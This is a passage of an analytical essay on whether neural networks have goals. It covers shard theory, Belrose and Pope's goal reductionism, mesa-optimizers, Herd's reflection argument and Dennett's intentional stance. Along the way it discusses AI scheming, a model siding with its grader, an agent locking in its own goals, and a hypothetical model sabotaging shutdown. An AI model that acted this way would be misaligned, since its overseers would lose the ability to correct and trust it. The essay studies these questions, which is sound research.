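The baby example shows why shard theorists are dissatisfied with utility functions. The baby is nearly three times as likely to go for juice as for company when the pouch is in view, but nearly three times as likely to go for company when the pouch is under the blanket, even if it saw where the pouch went and could easily get it out. A function that scores only juice and company must rank them the same way in both cases. We could make the function fit by counting "juice that was visible beforehand" as a separate outcome, but it would then need a separate entry for every context, which makes it a roundabout way of listing the shards' bids.

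*Shard Theory* describes a drinker who carefully avoids bars but drinks heavily once inside one. According to the theory, other shards keep the drinker away from anything that would activate the alcohol shard, but once it is active, they no longer control the drinker's behavior.

The overview also considers a student who turns down a top law school for fear that it would make her more selfish. It claims that this is mysterious if she has a fixed utility function, since the money would further her other aims. That seems wrong, because an agent with a fixed utility function would also avoid an experience that would give it a different one. However, a fixed utility function doesn't explain why law school would change what she wants. In shard theory, the change happens because a career that keeps rewarding selfish choices strengthens the computations behind them.

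In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist questioned whether goals are fixed, without relying on shards. Arguments about AI risk tend to assume that an AGI, meaning an AI with general intelligence at or above the human level, has a terminal goal that controls all its abilities. In this picture, some of the abilities, such as inferring what people are thinking or finding simple explanations for observations, pursue their own subgoals and do all the useful work, but they can never change the terminal goal. Nostalgebraist asked why anyone should assume this, and in particular why no internal process could update the goal. An AGI might instead resemble nostalgebraist, who is uncertain about morality and open to persuasion.

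A common answer is that an agent would guard its terminal goal, like Turner's trash-collecting robot. This explains why the goal would last once an agent had it, but not how training would produce such an agent. A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay suggested that learning systems have something closer to a continuous distribution over goals, which depends strongly on the situation and shifts as the systems encounter new situations. The commenter thought that moral uncertainty would arise by default in systems that learn from complicated rewards, but was less confident that a system much smarter than people would be open to being persuaded by them.

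### Turner's concession about convergence

Turner still expects a wide range of shard-based minds to settle into maximizing expected utility, as he told Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to debates on AI risk. His example was an agent with one shard for dogs and one for diamonds. The dog shard makes the agent daydream about dogs at work, so it does worse in life and ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds than it could have had. Both shards would therefore favour a way of making decisions that prevented the daydreaming. Turner thinks the agent would adopt such a method if it had enough time and could modify itself.

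An agent that has stopped wasting opportunities behaves as though it were maximizing a utility function, in this case a weighted sum of dogs and diamonds. Suppose the daydreaming agent gets 4 dogs and 4 diamonds a year, and it could instead have 7 dogs and 2 diamonds, 5 of each, or 2 dogs and 7 diamonds. If it counts dogs and diamonds equally, the best option is 5 of each, with a total of 10. If it counts each dog twice, the best is 7 dogs and 2 diamonds, with a total of 16. No positive weights make 4 of each the best, because 5 of each always beats it. If the agent can also choose between its options by lottery, every option that wastes nothing has the highest total, or ties for it, under some choice of weights.

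Turner called his claim "somewhat mild". He thinks such an agent designs its utility function to serve what it already cares about. If it could foresee that following some function would fill half the universe with degenerate objects that barely counted as dogs, it would reject that function. It also wouldn't spend much effort deciding what to do in situations it never expects to meet. Wei Dai replied that the shards might choose a bad function by mistake, or choose one that suits the AI and not us. He added that competition might force AIs to become optimizers before they are ready.

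If Turner's concession is right, "utility function" may describe future networks well even if it describes today's badly, and the usual arguments about risk are mostly about those future networks. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* warns that once an agent plans competently towards a few outcomes, its older heuristics may become useless and disappear. Its behaviour would then depend on very few goals, so a small error in any of them could have an enormous effect.

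Critics have complained that the theory does not explain how the change would happen. One wrote that it begins with simple rules such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it", and ends with shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with each other. This leaves out the steps in between, and it moves the original problem of how heuristics turn into an agent to the shards inside the agent. Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap. He said that he burned out before getting past the introductory material, and that he turned to experiments, including some on a maze-solving network.

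The gap remained in March 2026, when someone on the forum LessWrong asked *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* The person who gave the fullest answer said that the theory describes the decisions of current language models fairly well, since they are not maximizers and do not treat reward as their target. But the respondent expected both of these to change by default as models become more intelligent and reflect more, and cited no experiment for this. The questioner pointed out that one well-known summary of the theory includes the thesis that "agentic shards will seize power". It was therefore unclear whether the theory was meant to hold after that happened.

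In reply to *Another argument against maximizer-centric alignment*, one person argued that evidence that current models are not dangerous maximizers shows only that they are not AGI yet. Today's models may not show how later ones will work. But if no observation of a less capable system could count against the prediction that AGI will be a dangerous maximizer, the case for that prediction must rest entirely on theory.

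### Belrose and Pope against goal realism

In 2024 Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, argued more generally against the idea that AIs have underlying goals. Their essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), was a response to the argument that AIs will probably scheme against people because so many possible goals would lead them to. Belrose later explained that the part about goals was "an argument in the alternative", for readers who accepted some version of that reasoning despite the essay's other objections.

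Belrose and Pope define goal realism as the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental, so an AI behaves as it does because of its goal. They prefer goal reductionism, which holds that goal-talk is only a way of categorizing patterns of behaviour. On this view, the AI learns many heuristics that apply in particular contexts, and people may then find it convenient to describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. The AI may even describe itself this way, but the behaviour still comes first. Belrose has called goals "somewhat useful fictions" that help predict a system's behaviour in some domains and mislead people in others. She added that the essay was not meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

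Belrose and Pope also think that training is unlikely to produce what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a goal slot. Carlsmith was describing how some people talk about AI, as if a network had a general engine for achieving goals and a separate slot that held the goal, so that changing the slot's contents would redirect the whole engine. Belrose and Pope argue that specialized systems usually do better than this. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a system ready to pursue any goal must keep information that is useless for its current one, and can't use shortcuts that work only for that goal.

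A system that stores its answers needs much more memory to be flexible than one that works them out. In the grid with an exit, a table that leads to one exit needs 24 entries, while a table that works for an exit on any of the 25 squares needs 600. If the exit never moves, 576 of those entries are never used. The planning program handles all 25 exits with the same few lines of code, although it must calculate more on every turn.

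John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who expects training to favour general-purpose search, objected to inferring a network's structure from how it was trained. Evolution shaped whole organisms and never assembled them from separately trained parts, yet organisms turned out very modular. One of the essay's authors replied that "modular" was too vague a concept to be useful. Millidge's argument also seems weaker for language models than for networks with a single job, because developers train language models to carry out whatever instructions users give them, which requires some way to redirect the models' abilities. But an instruction fills a slot for temporary tasks, and this doesn't show that the model also has a slot for a terminal goal.

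### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope also argue that even if a network contained an objective, we might learn little from it about what the network's behaviour is aimed at. They imagine a hospital that plans its operations by computer. A language model writes N plans, and a classifier trained on past cases estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system picks the plan with the lowest estimate, so it has an internal objective if anything does.

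Some invented numbers show how it would behave. Suppose that 90% of the plans that the language model writes are ordinary ones, which the classifier gives a 3% chance of a lawsuit. Another 9.99% are unusually careful and get an estimate of 1%. One plan in ten thousand tells the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never gets round to the surgery. The classifier gives this plan 0.1%, because in its training cases cleaning went with safety. The system then picks each kind of plan with these probabilities:

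| Plans written (N) | Ordinary | Careful | Cleaning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

The classifier is the same in every row, but the system goes from planning surgery normally to never operating. The outcome depends on both which plans the language model tends to write and how the classifier scores them. Belrose and Pope therefore compare the inner objective to a Bayesian update. The objective starts from the probabilities the language model already assigns to plans and shifts probability towards plans with low scores.

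Belrose and Pope also argue that increasing N would not turn the system into a schemer. Blackmailing the administrators into cancelling all surgery might prevent lawsuits, but the classifier has learned only what distinguished safe plans from risky ones in hospital records. There is no reason to expect it to give the blackmail plan an extreme score, and a plan that replaced the blackmail with more checking and cleaning would score better. Searching harder finds plans that exploit the classifier's errors, and these need not be ingenious ways to avoid lawsuits. Belrose and Pope grant that a real network probably wouldn't search by guessing at random and then choosing once, but they still expect the same problem wherever a system uses internal scores to select among its own computations.

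The example shows that an internal objective does not determine behaviour by itself, but Belrose and Pope go further and call inner goals irrelevant. If the hospital replaced the lawsuit classifier with one that estimated cost, the system would start to choose cheap plans, so the objective does explain part of its behaviour. The planner also goes wrong only because its scores are inaccurate for unusual plans. Near the end of a game, where AlphaZero scores positions by the rules, more search does improve its play. A real network could fall anywhere between these two cases, depending on how well its internal scoring worked for plans unlike those in training. Wentworth largely accepted that an internal goal may not correspond neatly to anything in the outside world, but he expected training to make such goals roughly match real features of it.

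### Fodor's frog

Belrose and Pope also argue that goal realism has absurd consequences for biology. The philosopher Jerry Fodor considered a frog that snaps at flies. Where frogs live, small black dots in the air are usually flies, so a frog that aims at black dots catches as many flies as a frog that aims at flies, and natural selection cannot favour one over the other. Fodor was certain that there was a fact about which one the frog aims at, so he concluded that something was wrong with the theory of natural selection.

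Most people would rather give up the idea that the frog has a precise goal than give up natural selection. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg argued that Fodor's mistake was to assume the frog has a perfectly precise inner goal for selection to determine. Belrose and Pope apply this to AI, arguing that if goals never have precise contents, gradient descent doesn't have to do the seemingly impossible and give a network exactly the right one. It only has to produce systems that behave well in all the situations they are likely to encounter.

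Fodor's puzzle may well rest on a mistake about goals, but solving it does not tell us how a network will behave in situations that nobody thought likely and that its training did not cover. Suppose someone puts the frog in a room full of drifting soot. It snaps at the soot until it starves, even if there is no answer to whether it mistook the soot for flies or correctly detected dots. A commenter on the essay made a similar point about people, citing fertility rates of 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China. Evolution produced people who reliably had children in earlier environments, but many now choose to have few or none.

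Many philosophers respond differently from Rosenberg, holding that a signal's meaning depends on the role it played in the environment where it evolved. On that view, the frog's signal could be about flies, because it helped the frog's ancestors catch flies and so survive. Wentworth, who brought up this approach, regards it as a placeholder until someone works out a better one.

### Predicting an AI from its training data

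Belrose and Pope think that reductionism makes an AI's goals easy to predict. They argue that nearly all AI systems learn to imitate some distribution of training data, and that if the people in the data pursue a goal, we can usefully describe a system that imitates them well as pursuing a similar one. They extend this to reinforcement learning by treating REINFORCE as a generalized form of imitation, in which the network copies behaviour that earned more reward than expected and moves away from behaviour that earned less. In their view, goal realism leads only to unfalsifiable speculation about an "inner actress" with alien motives.

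They acknowledge that data can illustrate many conflicting patterns, and that nobody knows which will prevail in unfamiliar situations or over long stretches of independent work. These cases matter most for arguments about risk. The charge of unfalsifiability also seems too strong. As one commenter noted, it would hold only if examining a network's internals could never reveal whether it has such motives.

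Wentworth thought the argument amounted to behaviourism, which tried to explain what people do without referring to their inner states. He expected the reasons that led psychologists to abandon behaviourism to apply to language models too. A co-author of the essay replied that behaviourism has a much stronger case in AI, because the equations of a training algorithm directly raise the probability of some actions and lower that of others.

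That is true of the actions that training rewards, but the algorithm makes them more likely by changing weights, and different weight changes can favour the same action in training but different actions later. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues revealed o3's growing tendency to side with the grader, which a record of its rewarded programs would not have shown. A reductionist could fairly reply that this was also an experiment on behaviour, but the researchers would have had no reason to run it without the hypothesis that the model represents its grader.

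### Whether behaviour comes before goals

All of this relies on the claim that behaviour is more fundamental than goals, which Belrose and Pope defend in a footnote. They argue that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour changes in at least one possible situation, since a difference that never affected behaviour would have no practical consequences. Philosophers say in such cases that goals supervene on behaviour, and they often take this as a sign that behaviour is more fundamental.

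The sign can mislead, as a combination safe shows. Changing the safe's combination always changes its behaviour, because a different sequence of numbers will then open it. But the combination depends on how the wheels inside are set, and a locksmith who examines them can work it out without trying any numbers. An AI's goal might likewise depend on its internal mechanism and be discoverable by examining it. Wentworth made the same point more generally when he said that a thorough reductionist can still reduce goals to something in the mechanism.

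A LessWrong reviewer later accused the essay of "terrible greedy reductionism" for trying to do away with goals. "Greedy reductionism" is a term from Daniel Dennett, whom Belrose and Pope cite as an ally, and it means explaining a thing by skipping the levels of organization that make it work. The charge is fair if Belrose and Pope mean that no internal structure could count as a goal. It is weaker if they mean only that training rarely produces one, but then they need evidence about networks rather than an argument about what is fundamental.

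Overall, Wentworth thought the section was probably "mostly-true of LLMs [large language models], false of humans", but that most of its arguments were too confused to provide much evidence about either. He also noted in 2024 that language models can imitate the search people do by thinking aloud, although the agents of the time did it badly. Developers have since trained models such as o3 to reason at length before they answer, so this exception now covers much more.

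If he is right about people, his view also counts against extending shard theory from babies to adults. *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context resembles what psychologists know about conditioning. But it leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make values less specific to the situations in which people learned them.

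### Whether one can hold both views

Pope co-wrote both shard theory and the essay against goal realism, and people often treat them as one position. Both reject the idea that a network has a single goal that directs everything else. But shard theory replaces that goal with other internal structures, whereas goal reductionism is a claim about what the word "goal" describes. For example, the planner and the table on the grid make the same moves from every square, so a goal reductionist can describe both as heading for the exit and has no reason to say that their goals differ as long as nothing on the grid changes. A shard theorist would still want to know how each program chooses its moves.

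Evidence could also refute one view without refuting the other. If researchers found that a network uses one scoring rule in every situation and has no separate computations for separate contexts, shard theory would be wrong about that network. Goal reductionism could still be right, because Belrose and Pope argue from the hospital planner that a scoring rule inside a system need not be the goal of its behaviour.

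One can be a realist about shards and a reductionist about the goals of the whole system. On this view, a baby reaches for a juice pouch because of a shard, a computation that reward strengthened, and "the baby wants juice" is a convenient summary of what that computation does. Belrose and Pope seem to have something like this in mind when they write that an AI learns heuristics which people may choose to interpret as a goal. But this position requires giving up the broader claim that motives are only descriptions, because a shard is a kind of motive, and shard theorists use it to explain behaviour. They even say that shards care about things in the world, such as juice. If a shard can be about juice, it is hard to see why a larger structure could not be about some outcome in the same way.

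The combination is hardest to defend for the agents in Turner's concession. The overview *Shard Theory* describes shards as "what utility functions look like for bounded trained agents", not as an alternative to utility functions. Suppose the dog shard and the diamond shard agree on weights, and the agent then scores all its plans by the weighted sum. The agent would have an internal objective that someone could find and edit, and changing the weights would change its behavior in every situation. Shard theory would explain how the objective came about. A goal reductionist would have to deny that it was the agent's goal, even though the agent had adopted it to decide what to do.

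## The view that capable networks contain a goal

The dog-and-diamond agent would have an objective because its shards agreed on one. Many researchers expect capable networks to develop an objective without such an agreement, because training favours networks that have one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) warned that AGIs trained like today's best models could learn "internally-represented goals" that carry over to situations unlike their training.

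*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of what such a goal would be. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through settings of the weights. If gradient descent produces a network that also searches in this way, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and the network's objective function a mesa-objective.

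The definition depends on what happens inside a system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the only search took place when someone designed it. An observer could still infer an objective from its behaviour, such as "score 1 for doing whatever a bottle cap does, and 0 otherwise". Hubinger and colleagues call this a behavioural objective and agree that even a brick has one. A mesa-objective has to be part of the calculation that picks the output, so the objection that a utility function can fit anything doesn't apply to it. The two programs on the grid, the planner and the table, make the same moves, but only the planner is an optimizer.

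### Why training might favour search

Training can improve a network's behaviour by tuning its heuristics, or by building a search procedure that works out what to do when the network runs. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two with a simple model. Suppose a network will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can do P bits of optimization in total, where one bit cuts the set of remaining candidates in half. Building a searcher that does x bits of work in each situation costs f(x) bits, and training divides whatever is left among the N situations. Each situation then gets

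(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and f(x) is x². With one situation, the best x is half a bit of search, and tuning supplies about 1,000 bits. With ten situations, search should supply 5 bits in each and tuning 97.5. With a hundred, all 1,000 bits should go into producing the searcher, which then supplies about 32 bits in each situation, whereas tuning alone would have supplied 10.

The model rests on the large assumption that no heuristic helps in more than one situation. If one heuristic worked in all hundred situations, training would not have to be split between them. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of their simplifications are questionable. Still, the model explains why they expect search in systems that deal with the real world, where most situations are new in some respect, but not in a system that plays tic-tac-toe.

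Their other main argument, from compression, is that training tends to favour policies with short descriptions, and search can be a short description of very complicated behaviour. In a maze with 10,000 junctions and two ways to go at each, writing down the route takes 10,000 bits. A search program of 400 characters takes about 3,200 bits, and it solves every other maze too. Training on a single maze might therefore still produce a general maze-solver.

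John Wentworth argues that training favors policies with short descriptions because they need fewer of a network's weights. The other weights can take almost any value, so more settings of the weights produce such a policy, and training is more likely to land on one of them. He also argues that the search should accept many different goals because it can then be reused on subproblems. Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle may first look for a route to Sacramento, and then for a route from there. A procedure that takes any destination can call itself on each part of the journey, so the parts don't need separate route-finders. Long and varied tasks contain many such subproblems, so a network trained on them gets more use out of the procedure.

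But compression favours any short program, whether or not it searches. A program that gets out of a maze by following the right-hand wall needs even fewer instructions than one that searches a map. Search has an advantage only when the task requires more than getting out of a simple maze, such as finding the shortest route or escaping a maze with loops.

Some pressures also work against search. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if training penalizes slow networks, it should favour heuristics worked out in advance. Gradient descent also moves in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that doesn't improve performance until most of its parts are in place. But they think a network can search more easily if it can store intermediate results, and that a network which has to predict people may learn to model their planning and then reuse the same machinery to plan for itself.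 Both points apply to language models, which can write out their reasoning as they go and learn from human text.

Wentworth himself doubts, though with low confidence, that general-purpose search is a compact solution for current architectures. A critic who co-wrote the essay against goal realism told him that networks might even be biased away from search, and asked him to define the term rigorously. Wentworth answered that nobody understands search or the biases of training well enough to make the argument formal. So the compression argument makes it reasonable to look for internal search, but it doesn't establish whether any particular network has it.

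### Reflection as a route to a goal

In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), Seth Herd describes how a goal could form after training. He imagines a future language-model agent called SuperClaude, which behaves well and has no optimizer hidden in its weights. Its work requires it to keep track of what each subgoal is for. When it has finished sorting some product reviews, it asks why it was sorting them and recalls that the user wanted an evaluation of the product. It might then ask why it does what users want. Only some kind of label distinguishes the user's request from the agent's own subgoals, so the habit of asking what a subgoal is for could easily extend to the request itself.

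Herd thinks this could lead the agent to settle its priorities. An agent that wants to make paperclips and collect stamps can't put its full effort into both. Once it notices this, it also has reason to worry that a less important goal will later displace a more important one, so it should decide which goals matter most and try to bind its future self to that decision. To do this, it needs only a memory that carries its conclusions into later decisions, whereas Turner's agent needed the ability to modify itself.

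He once hoped this process would make an agent's stated goals permanent while they were still good. He now thinks this is unlikely by default, because an agent about to make its goals permanent has a strong reason to check first what they really are. It might conclude that its goal is to be helpful as its creators intended, or that "following instructions" only meant acting on whatever text came earlier, whether or not a person wrote it.

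Herd agrees with critics of goal realism that language models do not have clearly defined top-level goals, so on his account "terminal goal" might refer to nothing in a model when training ends but to something in it later. He also grants that a model might decide it doesn't need lasting goals, but he thinks this would be unstable, because its task would eventually be to pursue some goal as well as it could, and making that goal permanent would help. An agent with persistent memory would have to do this only once. However, a note in memory recording the goal affects later behaviour only if the network still acts on such notes, which depends on its weights.

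There is little evidence either way. Herd found no experiment that directly studied how reasoning about goals changes them. In his one long conversation with Claude Opus 4.1, the model more or less spontaneously raised the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals, but it needed a lot of prodding to get far into the subject.

### What AlphaZero concedes to the realist

Some systems clearly contain an objective. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, describes how the program learns move probabilities and value estimates entirely from self-play and uses them to guide its search. A value estimate ranges from −1, for a certain loss, to +1, for a certain win. The search explores moves that seem likely or promising in more depth, and comes to favour those that lead to positions with high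 values. Anyone with the program can find this number and see how altering it changes the moves.

Language agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a task, are another case. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023) describes them as storing their goals in sentences that people can read. Editing a stored goal changes the agent's plans.

"Optimization target" can refer to something inside a system that includes a trained network. AlphaZero, for example, has an internal objective that helps explain its moves. But programmers built AlphaZero's search and the language agent's file for goals, so neither shows that gradient descent would create something similar on its own. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network without built-in search could plausibly become good at chess only by learning something like a tree search. Experiments on internal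 planning can test this prediction.

A value estimate is also not the same as a terminal goal. In Marklund and colleagues' terms, it corresponds to V, the value of a state, and not to r, the reward for being in it. A position with an extra queen might have a value of 0.9, though AlphaZero gets no reward for having a queen. The value is a forecast of the final result, so it puts means and ends on a single scale. We can use it to predict which position the program will choose next, but not what the program would still pursue if doing so led to nothing else. The rule that scores finished games corresponds to r, and it is in the program's code, outside the network.

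This matters when someone tries to change the goal. Suppose a programmer edits the scoring rule so that the player who gets checkmated wins. The program then plays well near the end of a game, where the new rule supplies the scores. In the opening, the network still forecasts the results of ordinary chess, so the program tries to reach positions that would win ordinary chess. Reversing the sign of every forecast wouldn't fix this, because a position is lost in ordinary chess when the opponent can force checkmate, and under the new rule the opponent would avoid doing so. The network would have to learn its forecasts again, even though changing the goal took only one line of code.

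Aske Plaat points out in *Learning to Play* (2020) that the same AlphaZero design learned Go, chess and shogi, but a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero's search, which people wrote, works for all three games, while each trained network is specialized. This gives some support to the claim that goal slots require a lot of resources.

### Replacing the goal as a test

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed aligning a network by changing its internal goal, a plan he called "just retarget the search". The plan assumes that the network has an internal concept of something we would want it to aim at, such as what the user intends, and a general-purpose search process that takes a goal as input. Researchers would find both and rewire the search to aim at the concept.

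If the plan worked, nobody would need to worry that the network had learned a different goal from the one its training rewarded. People would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth did not think the plan was robust enough to try on a superintelligence. It also provides a clear test of realism, because if a network has a separate goal that directs everything it does, replacing that goal should redirect all its abilities at once.

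Commenters on the proposal doubted that a system's abilities would carry over to a new goal. One gave the example of A*, a route-finding algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to choose where to search first. A new goal would need a new way of making the estimate, and a very capable system would presumably depend on much more specialized methods. Wentworth replied that a system can generate such estimates itself by ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, a usable estimate for any destination. Another commenter argued that if the chess program Stockfish were given a goal about its number of pawns instead of winning, its methods for judging who is winning and its stored tables of endgames would no longer help.

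Both seem right about their own examples. Straight-line distance reflects the layout of the maze, which stays the same when the destination changes, whereas an endgame table records what leads to one particular result. Wentworth expects most useful heuristics to be of the first kind because limits on time and money affect nearly every project. A network's performance after its goal was swapped would show how much of its skill depended on the old goal.

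A commenter who had expected the plan to fail asked whether it would work on an adult human, given complete knowledge of the brain and the ability to edit it. Wentworth thought it basically would, because people can take on almost any task. For example, within a couple of years, one person he knew had built a prototype of an office, set a website's moderation policies and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. Wentworth would change only the "outermost call", the search that does not serve a larger search, and leave the person free to set subgoals. He expected the edited person to pursue the target single-mindedly and be quite unlike an ordinary human, because most people act mainly out of habit and are often unsure what to aim their search at.

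That admission is a problem for anyone looking for terminal goals, because it describes a person who has a goal slot but keeps nothing in it permanently. The same could be true of a language model, which changes tasks whenever a user changes the prompt. Redirecting the model's current task would therefore show only that it can take on goals. To find a terminal goal, researchers would have to replace something that stays the same across prompts and show that the model's behaviour changed on all of them.

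### What an investigator would find

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith warns against assuming that a network stores its goal in a distinct place, even though much of the report is about AIs with dangerous goals. He writes that reinforcement learning leaves open "what internal objectives (if any)" it creates. He makes the weaker claim that models may pursue goals and that goals somewhere near reward are a natural guess.

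In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers train a model to collect gold coins in an environment where nothing else is gold, then move it to one where gold cupcakes are easier to get. A model whose goal is coins still goes for the coins, while one whose goal is gold things in general goes for the cupcakes. The two models would have different goals even if hundreds of overlapping mechanisms produced their behavior. Carlsmith also doubts that there is a single correct answer to which goal a training process specified.

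The versions of realism therefore lead to different predictions:

| Version | What an investigator would find | Effect of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean goal slot | One search process that serves many tasks, with a separate representation of the goal | All abilities serve the new goal |
| Objective with specialized heuristics, as in AlphaZero | Scores that affect choices, along with shortcuts that suit only one goal | Some behaviour changes, but the shortcuts still serve the old goal |
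| Carlsmith's weaker claim | Consistent pursuit of something in new situations, perhaps with no single part responsible | Possibly no single edit redirects the model |
| Goals from reflection | Competing tendencies at first, and later a settled ranking that the agent consults | Changing the ranking changes its long-term behaviour |

Some realists would not expect any of this in today's language models. Steve Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), claims that when a language model outputs part of a skilful plan, it does so almost entirely because a human would output the same thing in similar circumstances. The brain-like AGI he expects later would do so because the output belongs to an explicit plan the AI wants to carry out. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) agrees that there is no evidence of an inner planner in language models, and concludes that they cannot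 become AGI.

This form of realism therefore depends on a prediction about future models. Language models have become much more capable since 2023. If they go on to do everything people expected of AGI, and researchers still find no inner planner, supporters of this view will have to give up the claim that general intelligence requires one.

An investigator would also need to know what to look for. *Searching for Search* (2022) points out that some algorithms plainly count as search, but that "we don't even know what 'search' is" in general. Failing to find a familiar algorithm such as tree search would therefore be weak evidence that a network doesn't search. Even without an agreed definition, finding a part that scores plans, and redirecting the network by changing that part, would be strong evidence of an internal objective.

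## The view that goals are patterns in behaviour

If the dispositional reading is right, a network can have a goal without any part that scores plans, as long as it would reliably bring about some outcome. This view owes most to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we apply the laws of physics to its parts. We take the design stance when we assume it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. We take the intentional stance when we work out what it believes and wants, and expect it to do whatever makes sense given those beliefs and desires.

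Often only the intentional stance is practical. Nobody can follow the millions of steps by which a chess program chooses a move, but a player who leaves a queen undefended can expect the program to take it. Dennett thinks we can call beliefs and desires real as long as talking about them predicts behaviour this well.

### The program that brought its queen out early

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticize a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, because an opponent could usually chase that queen around the board. But nothing in the program amounted to the statement "I should get my queen out early". The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *Inexplicit Information* (1986), accepted that such descriptions are common and useful, but he wanted to know how they relate to what a program actually represents. He imagined several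 programs that might have this habit:

- One contains an instruction to move the queen early and simply carries it out. Cummins compares it to a rubber band, which stretches when someone pulls it.
- Another looks for aggressive moves, starting with the least valuable pieces. Few moves are aggressive at the start of a game, so it soon gets to the queen.
- Another has poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit them until it has to use the queen to protect its knights. In this case, Cummins remarks, bringing the queen out is the opponent's goal.

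Cummins held that a program can carry out a rule without believing it. To believe the rule, the program would need a representation of it that it could reason with and check against evidence.

The cause of the habit also affects what each program does when conditions change. The program with poor tactics would keep its queen at home against a beginner who failed to exploit them, but the one with the instruction would still bring its queen out. A defender of Dennett could answer that this is a difference in behaviour, so someone who watched games against enough kinds of opponent could tell the programs apart without looking inside them. But someone who had seen only games against strong players could not, and people usually know an AI system's behaviour over a limited range of situations too.

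### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposes that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example is a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, with each row alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but describing the stripes takes far fewer. If a printer flips some dots at random, the sender can describe the stripes and then list the exceptions. With the most efficient code, the exceptions take about 420 bits if the printer flips a tenth of the dots and about 730 if it flips a quarter. If it flips half, the exceptions take all 900 bits, so describing the stripes saves nothing.

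Dennett applies this to John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours that are on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and any other cell turns off. Some groups of cells travel across the grid, and mathematicians have proved that one could build a general-purpose computer out of such groups. He imagines such a computer playing chess. An observer could predict its next move by updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, or by treating it as a player that wants to give checkmate and looking for a good move. The second method is enormously quicker, but it sometimes gives the wrong answer because the program may play imperfectly.

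Every cell in the grid follows the same simple rule, and no individual cell has a goal. Yet an observer who knew only the rule could miss the true and useful fact that the cells together are playing chess. Someone who knew every weight of a neural network could similarly miss something true and useful about its behaviour.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs would be real only if the brain contained structures corresponding to them. Dennett replied that an orderly pattern can result from many small processes, none of which follows that order. Selection can produce a system that reasons well even though the rules of good reasoning aren't written anywhere in it, much as a bird's wing conforms to aerodynamic principles without containing a statement of them. On this view, a network made up entirely of shards could still have a goal.

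### A fact about the system or a tool for the observer

People who say that goals are patterns in behaviour may mean that the pattern is a fact about the system, which observers can overlook or get wrong. Or they may mean only that it is useful to describe the system as having the goal, in which case asking whether it really has the goal is just asking how useful the description is.

Dennett is closer to the first position. He contrasts his view with Richard Rorty's, on which such patterns exist only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett asks how Rorty would then distinguish explaining people by their desires from explaining them by astrology, which also has many satisfied users. Dennett's own answer is that people have got rich by selling astrology's patterns but never by betting on them. He also thinks finding a pattern that predicts behaviour means finding a cause. For example, a "Free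 Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws bigger crowds in New York than in Tokyo, and what passers-by take the sign to mean predicts this better than the colour of its letters. This makes Dennett an awkward ally for goal reductionists, who treat goals as labels for behaviour that comes first.

Dennett doesn't think the facts always settle which pattern a system has. He imagines Brown and Jones, who have different theories of what Ella believes and wants. Both predict her behaviour well over the long run and treat their occasional failures as noise. Once, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right this time, Jones may have been right in just as many of their disagreements. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which theory describes Ella's real beliefs and desires.

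This matters for AI because the disputed cases are often ones like Ella's. Suppose one researcher describes a model as wanting to help its users and another describes it as wanting approval. Their predictions might be equally accurate over a million ordinary conversations and still differ on whether the model would sabotage an attempt to shut it down. If Dennett is right, perhaps neither researcher has found the model's real goal, but there is still a fact about what the model would do. Dennett grants that someone who examined Ella in enough physical detail might have predicted her decision when neither theory could. So even someone who thinks goals are patterns in behaviour has a reason to look inside a network.

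Some philosophers object that Dennett's test counts too many patterns as real, because one can divide any data into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways. Dennett would accept that many patterns can be real at once, and that the choice between them depends partly on how much effort a prediction is worth and how dangerous a mistake would be. For a system that might do serious harm, this is a reason to prefer a complicated description that rarely fails over a simple one that fails more often.

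### Soares on wanting and long tasks

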